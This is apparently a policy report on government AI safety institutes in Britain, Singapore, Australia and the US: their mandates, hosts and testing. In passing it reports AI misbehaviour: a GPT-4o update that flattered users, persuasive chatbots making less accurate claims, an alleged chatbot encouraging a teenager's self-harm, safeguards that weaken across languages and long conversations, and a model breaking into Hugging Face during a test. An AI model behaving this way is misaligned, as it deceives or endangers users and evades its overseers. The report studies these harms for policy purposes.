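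The researchers also showed how a group with little money could catch up. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the second model selected the reply with the highest predicted effect. This raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A body whose mandate covered only frontier models could therefore miss a very persuasive system built from a small model.

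The model was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but its claims were also less accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims were probably not what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy may fall because a model making many claims runs out of reliable ones.

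All the participants were paid, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot. Changing someone's opinion also doesn't mean they will act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 14,779 participants, tested whether models could persuade people to act. Four of its five authors list UK AISI as an affiliation. The models tried to get people to sign real petitions, and a participant counted as signing only after entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had discussed something neutral.

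The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Citing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A government that relied only on the *Science* study might therefore have watched for chatbots that convert opponents and overlooked those that mobilise supporters.

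None of this fits the American phrase "demonstrable risks" very well. UK AISI acknowledged there was little evidence of anyone using such systems maliciously at scale. It studied persuasion because that might change, and it treats biological weapons the same way. But the institute does limit its scope. BBC's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* reports that the institute left out the environmental effects of computing, arguing that its job was to study social effects closely linked to what AI can do, not more "diffuse" economic or environmental ones.

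### Singapore's tests in ten languages

Singapore has made language and culture a central part of its testing. Developers do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in another language. Singapore's institute led a joint exercise with eight other members of the international network, including Britain, Japan and Kenya, to measure these differences.

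The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automatic grader was also less reliable in some cases, so a laboratory that relied on it could have drawn the wrong conclusion without noticing.

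In another exercise, in late 2024, Singapore invited people from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. They tried to make the models produce stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. A British or American team would have struggled to write those tests, because testers have to know a stereotype to recognise it.

The bias exercise belongs to a broad mandate. The translated prompts are useful under either a broad or a narrow one, since an attacker who wants help with malware can also translate the request. Singapore's wider interests therefore led it to a weakness that also matters for security. But its tests were shallower than the British ones, because several thousand prompts can show whether a model refuses but not whether it could take over a company network.

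### The case for a narrow mandate

Ministers rely most on the argument from severity. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by only one in a thousand, the expected toll would rise by a thousand deaths a year. A public body could reasonably put that ahead of harms that are more common but less serious. But nobody knows the real probability, and the conclusion depends almost completely on it. The argument also gives no reason to restrict a body to frontier models if smaller ones can cause the same damage.

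Scarcity of staff is a better reason for a narrow mandate. If ministers also asked UK AISI's specialists to check hiring software, facial recognition and benefit systems, the specialists would do each job worse. Most of that work also needs different skills. An employment lawyer and a statistician could examine a hiring system well without knowing how to attack a network.

Kyle's letter added that others were handling the other harms, citing his department's work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias. The challenge had awarded less than £500,000 to four projects in 2024, a tiny fraction of UK AISI's yearly budget. Existing regulators are a stronger answer, because Britain's data protection authority, equality commission and online safety regulator can all apply their own laws when a company uses AI. Italy's data protection authority did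 this in 2023, when it blocked the companion chatbot Replika over risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the developer €5 million.

A narrow mandate also keeps a testing body out of some political fights. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not explain how to make anthrax, but people disagree about what a fair answer on immigration would be. A body that grades answers on such topics will come under pressure whenever the government changes, as NIST did over its guidance on AI risk. The British exclusion of "bias or freedom of speech" may have protected UK AISI from some of that pressure. The drawback is that "bias" also covers errors that can be measured without taking a political side, such as a medical system missing a disease more often in women.

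### The case for a broad one

Supporters of a broad mandate point to harms that are already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, face recognition in public places, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. Some prisons profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. People often do not know that AI played a part in a decision about them, so they cannot easily complain.

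Public support may depend on attention to such harms, whatever Kyle believed about expectations. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 UK residents. Two thirds had encountered some harm from AI at least a few times, most commonly false information, fraud and deepfakes. It is reasonable for the public to want help with these, but the survey does not show that people want one body to do everything, and the renamed institute's mandate included fraud from its first day.

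Everyday and catastrophic harms can also have the same technical cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model, trained to rely too heavily on users' immediate approval, flattered them and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Models that learn to please their users or graders are also a central worry in alignment research. OpenAI admitted that summer that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in Mythos 5 on long tasks. A body that studies only cyberattacks may miss such warnings in ordinary products, which millions of people in effect test every day.

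The remaining argument is about gaps between regulators. Witnesses told the committee that Britain's approach was "deregulatory" and would not deal with harms that spread easily, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a submission from a European civil-society organisation, focused mainly on closing such gaps. Computer Weekly reported from a later hearing that Ofcom, the data protection authority and the equality commission cannot approve or refuse an AI product before launch. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicine, another profitable and useful industry, and said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator.

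On 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee recommended an independent statutory body covering the whole AI supply chain. Covering the whole chain matters because British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system. The committee found that developers can pass liability on to customers who have less money and know less about the risks. A council that buys a system to detect benefit fraud, for example, can't retrain the model inside it. Under the committee's plan, everyone in the chain would have to look for risks to human rights, according to their role and the seriousness of the danger.

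The body would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish offenders. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) sets out how the rules would vary with risk. Shopping assistants and simple office tools would have few duties, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee would ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions.

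It would also ban the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk causing widespread harm or escaping human control. The broadest proposal in British politics is therefore also one of the strictest on frontier AI. The Commons business committee's proposed regulator, by comparison, would mainly cover frontier developers. A single body could address both everyday and extreme harms, but it would have to set priorities between them, and the committee's risk levels only partly determine what those should be.

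The regulators told the committee that they preferred a body to coordinate them over a new authority that would take over their work, because AI is a general-purpose technology. They have an interest in saying so, but the equality commission does understand discrimination law better than a new AI regulator would for years. A coordinator could send complaints to the right place and leave that expertise where it is, though it could not stop a launch unless Parliament gave somebody that power.

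### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

A popular chatbot might respond sensibly when a teenager first mentions self-harm, but after weeks of conversation start to agree that nobody else understands her, and eventually encourage her to hurt herself. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 made broadly similar allegations when they sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which meant more than a million people a week.

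The company is best placed to notice such harm, because it has the conversations. The Californian parents allege that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. Under a narrow mandate, no AI safety body looks for such a pattern, though UK AISI might come close. It found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also found that when Character.AI, a companion app, went down, negative posts rose sharply in an online community for its users, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. This is evidence of dependence, but it does not show what a chatbot is telling a particular teenager.

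The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a body that would be the central place to raise concerns. If a doctor in Leeds and a teacher in Cardiff reported problems with the same product, that body could connect their reports more easily than several regulators with a few complaints each. But teenagers often hide such conversations, and some families would learn of them only after a death. Requiring companies to report what their own filters had flagged would probably reveal the problem much sooner than waiting for complaints.

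Testing the chatbot would be difficult because it would give sensible answers to direct questions about self-harm and pass. Testers would need to simulate vulnerable users over hundreds of long conversations and have clinicians judge the replies. They should repeat the work in several languages, given what Singapore found. UK AISI has many of the skills. Its researchers have analysed tens of thousands of persuasive conversations, and they used a simulator to study Mythos 5. Under a narrow mandate, however, they would usually prioritise the next cyber test over this chatbot. A new body with a broad mandate would have a clear duty to test it but might lack staff with the necessary skills.

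Encouraging serious self-harm is already a crime in Britain, and Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing in its duties on illegal content. Parliament wrote those duties for services where people share or search for material, which left out some private chatbots. In February 2026 ministers promised to close that gap. A regulator with a narrow subject can therefore deal with this harm, but only once Parliament has extended the law to cover it. The human rights committee's body could act against the developer as well as the company selling the app. Its power of prior approval would have helped only if officials had classed a general chatbot as high-risk and tested it for long enough.

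The case would fall well outside US CAISI's list of demonstrable risks. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Since January 2026, California has required operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In the EU, the AI Office could investigate a chatbot that a company had built on its own model, while a national authority would handle a start-up's app built on another company's model. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but officials would have to show that the chatbot's behaviour counted as such a technique.

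Britain could handle the case without asking UK AISI to take on every harm. Ofcom could receive the companies' reports, use its legal powers, and pay UK AISI to design the long tests. The design work might take four or five of the institute's specialists a few months, with help from outside clinicians. Ministers would need to reserve the specialists' time in advance. Otherwise, Ofcom's request could arrive in the same week as a new frontier model, and the institute would have good reason to test the model first.

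## What changes when the body sits in a ministry or at the centre of government?

Ministers could reserve UK AISI's specialists for Ofcom because the institute is part of a government department, not a separate legal entity. A host department makes many such decisions, and they can affect a safety body's work as much as its official mandate does.

### What a host controls

Any host, including a university or a standards agency, controls a safety body's budget, hiring, pay, publications, priorities, and access to ministers and secret intelligence.

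Parliaments usually vote money to departments, so an institute inside a ministry competes with the ministry's other programmes for funding. Its staff are civil servants, which limits what it can pay them. UK AISI can offer up to £145,000 only by adding a large technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. That exception needed approval from within government, and if the institute moved, its new host might not renew it.

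Testers in a ministry are civil servants who answer to ministers. Ministers can ask them to delay publishing a result, perhaps until the government has finished negotiating an investment with the company whose model did badly in the test, whereas university scientists generally publish when their work is ready. Ministers can also tell the testers what to work on next.

Access to ministers matters because a warning about hospital networks is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. In a large ministry, it may have to pass through several layers of officials first. Access to intelligence improves the tests, because testers who know how hostile states attack can build more realistic tasks. To get that intelligence, they need security clearances, secure rooms and an agency willing to share what it knows, which a government department can usually arrange more easily than a university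 can.

### Three positions in three years

Britain's institute has had three positions since 2023. The original taskforce formally belonged to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to both the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. By September 2023 the taskforce's advisory board included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Within months of being set up, the team had access to the top of government and the intelligence services.

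After the Bletchley Park summit, the institute became an ordinary directorate of DSIT. It kept its security links, and in a February 2025 letter Kyle listed its partners as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. DSIT was also a reasonable place for technical people, since it had drawn in specialists from industry, according to the Institute of Directors.

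Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister. He moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. He could do this without asking Parliament because no law establishes the institute.

| Position | Minister in charge | Who else in the same place promotes AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, 2023 | Prime minister and technology secretary | DSIT |
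| UK institute in DSIT, November 2023 to July 2026 | Technology secretary | DSIT |
| UK institute at the centre, since July 2026 | Prime minister, with an AI minister who attends Cabinet | An AI Taskforce with growth aims; officials who spread AI through the civil service |
| Australia's institute | Industry minister | The industry department |

### Why Burnham moved it

The government's reasons were in tension, because ministers wanted science and technology spread across departments but control of AI more centralised. In the House of Lords on 21 July, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Anderson argued that science and technology should not be treated as an isolated subject and that government would work better with them embedded in every department, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*. Baroness Smith, the leader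 of the Lords, justified the institute's move as part of a "whole-of-government approach from the centre", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026).

The Cabinet Office fact sheet on the changes presents the transfer as a way to speed up the use of AI across the civil service. This is an argument for centralising AI policy in general. The fact sheet gives no reason why people who test models for dangerous capabilities would do that work better from the Cabinet Office.

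One possible explanation is that the institute was caught up in a larger contest over digital government. People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, which had lost several digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said civil servants at the centre had always been annoyed about the loss. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment. But one part of the plan, the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, follows a 2024 recommendation from an Institute for Government commission. The office combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office under the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo (Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

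Lord Clement-Jones, whose urgent question had brought Anderson to the Lords, asked about four bodies, starting with the institute (Lords Whips' *Oral Questions*, 2026). Lord Tarassenko warned that the 12 months a reorganisation might take was "an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). TechUK and the Startup Coalition, which represent technology companies, had already predicted that breaking up DSIT would slow the institute's work (Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*). Both groups had their own reason to object, since their members were losing a department devoted to their industry.

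The Institute for Government, a think tank, had wanted a stronger centre, but one of its researchers, Dunlop, opposed this way of building it. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she estimates that restructuring departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, aligning salaries and lost productivity. She also doubts that centralising AI will do much to spread it through public services, because the Government Digital Service struggled to change departments' habits when it was in the Cabinet Office. Ball (2026), however, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, attributes the service's considerable early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments.

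Both could be right about different years, but the example has limited relevance to UK AISI. A digital service has to make reluctant departments change what they do. A testing team mostly needs good staff and access to models, and the Cabinet Office's authority over Whitehall does not help it persuade a company in San Francisco to grant that access. That authority could help after a test, when departments have to fix the weaknesses testers have found. This is the best argument for the move. *Why cyber must remain at the heart of government*, from CIISec, the information security profession's institute, similarly describes potential advantages in bringing AI nearer to the centre.

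### The transition

Two weeks after the announcement, MPs on the Commons science committee were still asking ministers where DSIT's teams would go (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026). Their chair, Chi Onwurah, worried that the departments receiving the work would lack the capacity to give it proper attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

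Koopman reports that three ministers finally set out the division in a letter in September, though some staff still did not know where they would work. The business department received AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and the culture department received cyber security. The institute went to the prime minister's new office, along with the AI Taskforce, chaired by the former science minister Patrick Vallance. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department.

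The institute therefore has a more powerful host but more departments to deal with. If it finds that a model can break into company networks and cyber policy needs to change, it now has to take the matter to another department. Under DSIT, the same secretary of state was responsible for the institute and cyber policy.

Any effect on the testing is harder to find. The transfer had taken effect in at least one respect by early September, when the Cabinet Office was answering journalists' questions about the institute, although the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November. In the months after the move, the institute published a frank account of its July accident, tested GPT-6 Astra before release and finished its hardest cyber range. None of the causes that UK AISI identified for the accident was related to the reorganisation, although the accident began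 on 25 July, three days after the Cabinet Office published its fact sheet.

Critics were therefore right that the reorganisation would leave officials in limbo for weeks. There is little evidence so far for their prediction that it would slow the institute, though some of the damage they feared, such as experienced people deciding to leave, could take longer than four months to appear. DSIT had also been an unsettled place to work. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, complaining of its low morale and "perpetual restructuring".

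### One person in two jobs

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes both as full-time roles. She started advising the prime minister in 2025, when the institute was still in DSIT, so the institute had a direct route to No 10 well before Burnham moved it.

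The arrangement let Leung explain test results to the prime minister without waiting for a briefing to pass between departments. A prime minister who hears that a model has completed a 32-step attack, for example, needs to know that nobody was defending the network. Leung also knew which questions ministers were asking and could design the institute's research to answer them.

But the adviser's job went well beyond safety. The Cabinet Office says that Leung supported work on economic growth, and Narayan thanked her for helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centre construction, and for securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. So she was helping to test companies' models while advising a government that wanted those companies to invest. There is no sign that this affected a result. Still, a company waiting for a verdict, or a member of the public reading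 a favourable one, could reasonably wonder whether she was acting as a scientist or for the prime minister's office.

Combining the jobs also meant that both lost their holder at once when Leung stepped back for personal reasons. The government announced her move on 23 September, the day before news broke of the White House's request to delay British testing. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, and the government promised to appoint a new adviser in due course. Her successor as adviser need not come from the institute. But the link between testing and No 10 has never depended on her alone, because Henry de Zoete, now one of the institute's directors, was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023.

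### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute wrote Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages of it to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript.

In one passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the other passage, they warned that on "the current course" AI could outpace human control, and again said they were highly uncertain.

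*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes a third passage, in which the directors wrote that current techniques for keeping models safe have significant limitations. They added that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This claim is narrower than a prediction that the techniques will fail, and a testing body is well placed to make it.

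Burnham went further than the directors. He told MPs that the prospect of self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", and a press release from the Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Reuters then attributed the first remark to the letter, although the transcript shows that the words were Burnham's. Within a day, a careful statement of uncertainty had become a more alarming one attributed to the institute. Any adviser to a prime minister runs this risk, and publishing the whole letter was the right remedy because readers could check what the directors had written.

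The letter is good evidence of the institute's influence. Burnham credited the institute with prompting his statement, and on the same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The evidence that the institute's new position caused this is weaker. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, he had taken advice from several sources, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote. A cyberattack on the pensions ministry the previous week had also made the subject urgent. Sunak had listened to the taskforce in 2023 too, when it was formally in DSIT, so the prime minister's interest may matter more than which department houses the institute.

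The letter is also weak evidence of the institute's independence, because its warning supported a case Burnham already wanted to make. A letter that embarrassed him would be a better test. He asked the institute to publish this one that afternoon, so he decided when the public saw it.

### Redirected, but not visibly silenced

Ministers have redirected the institute. Kyle narrowed its mandate in 2025, and he told the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. That instruction looks sensible in hindsight, because the institute's comparison of open and closed models became one of its most useful pieces of work. Kyle made both changes from an ordinary department, so moving a body away from the centre of government would not prevent such decisions.

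The prime minister can add work just as quickly. On 30 November, Burnham promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, which left it a few weeks at most. He also offered its expertise to other countries. The prime minister's attention may also bring more money. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say how much the institute would get. Hiring and training testers also takes time, and until then the existing staff have to meet each new promise while testing the next model.

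No public evidence shows that ministers have silenced the institute. It reported its own accident within weeks of joining the Cabinet Office, when officials there might have preferred to keep it quiet, and its director said publicly in September that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The institute published its simulations of GPT-6 Astra weeks after the model's release, but checking the results or giving OpenAI time to respond could explain the delay. This record is reassuring but not conclusive, because successful suppression would leave little trace.

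The conflict with growth is also partly a prediction. Narayan answers for the institute in one job and helps to attract AI investment in the other, so the responsibilities clearly overlap. But nobody has shown that a minister softened a finding or postponed a test to please an investor. Moving AI growth to the business department might have reduced the pressure, but the AI Taskforce has growth aims of its own.

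A law could protect the institute without moving it again, for example by giving its director the final say over what it publishes and requiring ministers to put their instructions in writing. Kyle's plan to make it an arm's-length body would have gone further, but it lapsed with his bill. Burnham's reorganisation created an arm's-length agency to run services such as civil service pensions and the government's cars, but it did not give the institute the same separation from ministers.

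### Australia's ministry-based institute

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million to set it up. It was to monitor and test new systems and advise ministers and regulators. Its position resembles that of the British institute before July 2026, though the British institute's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister.

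The department also leads Australia's effort to get more businesses using AI. If the institute found a serious weakness in a product that the department was encouraging companies to adopt, the industry minister would receive the warning but also have a reason to play it down. The minister could raise it in Cabinet, but if the minister did not, the institute's staff would have no direct route to the prime minister. This is a prediction from the institute's design, since it has been open for less than a year and has had no public dispute of this kind.

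An industry department also has advantages. It knows the companies that would have to fix a faulty product, and it is less exposed to a change of prime minister than an office built around the prime minister. For a small institute that will rarely be the first to test a frontier model, those working relationships may be more useful than being close to the prime minister. The institute's access to intelligence is more likely to be a weakness. A warning about an AI-assisted attack may first reach Australia's cyber and intelligence agencies, which belong to other parts of government, so the institute will need a standing agreement with them to hear of it in time to build a test.

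## What changes when a standards agency, research institute or network hosts it?

Like Australia's institute, the American centre belongs to a department that promotes industry, the Department of Commerce. But within that department it is part of NIST, a technical agency that has developed measurements and standards since 1901. Developers have cooperated with US CAISI there, but being part of NIST gave it little protection when the White House wanted to change its work in 2026. That autumn, the White House even renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

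### What NIST can and cannot give US CAISI

NIST has expertise in measurement and in stating the uncertainty of results. If a model breaks into a simulated network in three of ten attempts, that is fair evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about networks in general, and a careless report can confuse the two. NIST's technical document AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results, which makes that mistake harder.

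NIST does not regulate AI companies, and the leading developers have been willing to work with its centre. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed under the Biden administration to give it their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI has since asked the government to strengthen the centre. Because the centre tests OpenAI's models, this support does little to answer critics, cited by Araujo and colleagues, who worried that closeness to industry would make such institutes less impartial.

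The centre receives $10 million a year, the same as in 2024, when it had about a dozen staff. It also has limited access to classified information. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead only on "unclassified evaluations". Its testers can find out whether a model exploits a software flaw, but they may not know that a hostile state already uses the same flaw. They can ask the intelligence agencies but can't order them to answer. In November 2024 the centre began chairing a taskforce on AI and national security that included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, but it gained no control over their staff or budgets.

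### The June executive order

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, American officials disagreed about who should examine such models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who wanted to leave the industry alone. Commerce announced the three new testing agreements on 5 May, then removed the details from its website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. A draft executive order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test each new model, but President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

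The order he signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced this to "up to 30 days". Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects military networks, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

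The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before the public release instead. If British testers count as partners, the White House's September request that they wait was consistent with the order. Participation is voluntary, and nothing in the order authorises a licensing requirement.

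The Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the homeland security department (through its cyber agency, CISA) lead the work. They must consult NIST's director about the tests and the framework for access. The NSA's director makes the final decision about which models are covered and must consult others first, but not NIST, so the government's main AI testing centre has no guaranteed part in that decision.

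### Should the NSA set the threshold?

The administration had a reasonable case for turning to the NSA, because the order is mainly about hacking. The agency knows how foreign attackers work and can keep dangerous results secret. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote *CAISI Letter* to defend US CAISI, but he also called the NSA's cyber expertise critical and wanted the two to work together.

Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that US CAISI was already doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem: the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the agency chose a poor test, no independent expert would be in a position to notice.

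The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Outside organisations run these centres for the government under agreements that restrict other work, so the centres wouldn't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience of classified projects. Officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This extra check would take time, and the government may have 30 days or fewer.

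NIST's history supports the Federation's concern. In 2006 it published a cryptography standard that included a random number generator the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. After leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted such a back door, NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. An outside review in 2014 advised NIST to build up its own expertise so it would not have to defer to the NSA. Researchers could find the weakness because the standard was public, but the NSA's AI tests are not public.

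The scheme also raises practical doubts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order brings no new money and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would also make those systems attractive to spies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has cut agencies too deeply for people to trust its oversight, and expresses particular doubt about CISA.

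### What US CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told US CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

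Concern about misuse is a good reason to leave attack details out of a report, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because testers can give success rates and general warnings without explaining how to carry out the attack. On 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

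The pause was narrower than it first sounded. On 17 July the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on the Chinese open-weight model that UK AISI was also testing. The centre had finished the work on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The assessment found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, as UK AISI also found in its hacking challenges. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, according to the assessment. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also appeared that month.

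In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim was too broad, at least by early December, when NIST's news page listed new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The page also listed a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI with a task. But it listed no evaluation of an American model from after June.

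If that picture is complete, American buyers can read their government's findings about Chinese models but not about the American ones they are more likely to use. The centre's criticisms of Chinese models may then look selective, even if they are accurate. The US government's silence also did not keep this sort of information secret, since UK AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

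### A framework that companies had to remember

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Companies had earlier received a draft and sent back changes. When officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely largely on memory.

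Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is surprising, because nobody can recall one after its release. The exclusion applies to American open models as well as to those from Chinese developers, who probably would not have joined anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September added that companies had no process for publicly reporting incidents that their models caused before release. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test only two months earlier.

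The White House did not explain the secrecy when Semafor asked about it for *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Secrecy about the tests is defensible, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or how the government protects a company's secrets.

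The decision annoyed people who otherwise disagree about AI policy. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". The order does not authorize licensing, but his description has some merit because by mid-July the White House was already telling Anthropic and OpenAI which companies could use their new models. Semafor also reported a worry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew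 little about.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would change who is in charge by putting oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

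### From NIST towards the White House

US CAISI also lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press reports that its director was hired and fired within days in April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration changed its plan to appoint the researcher, Burns. The article later withdrew a statement that he would leave the centre. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, stayed until July, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

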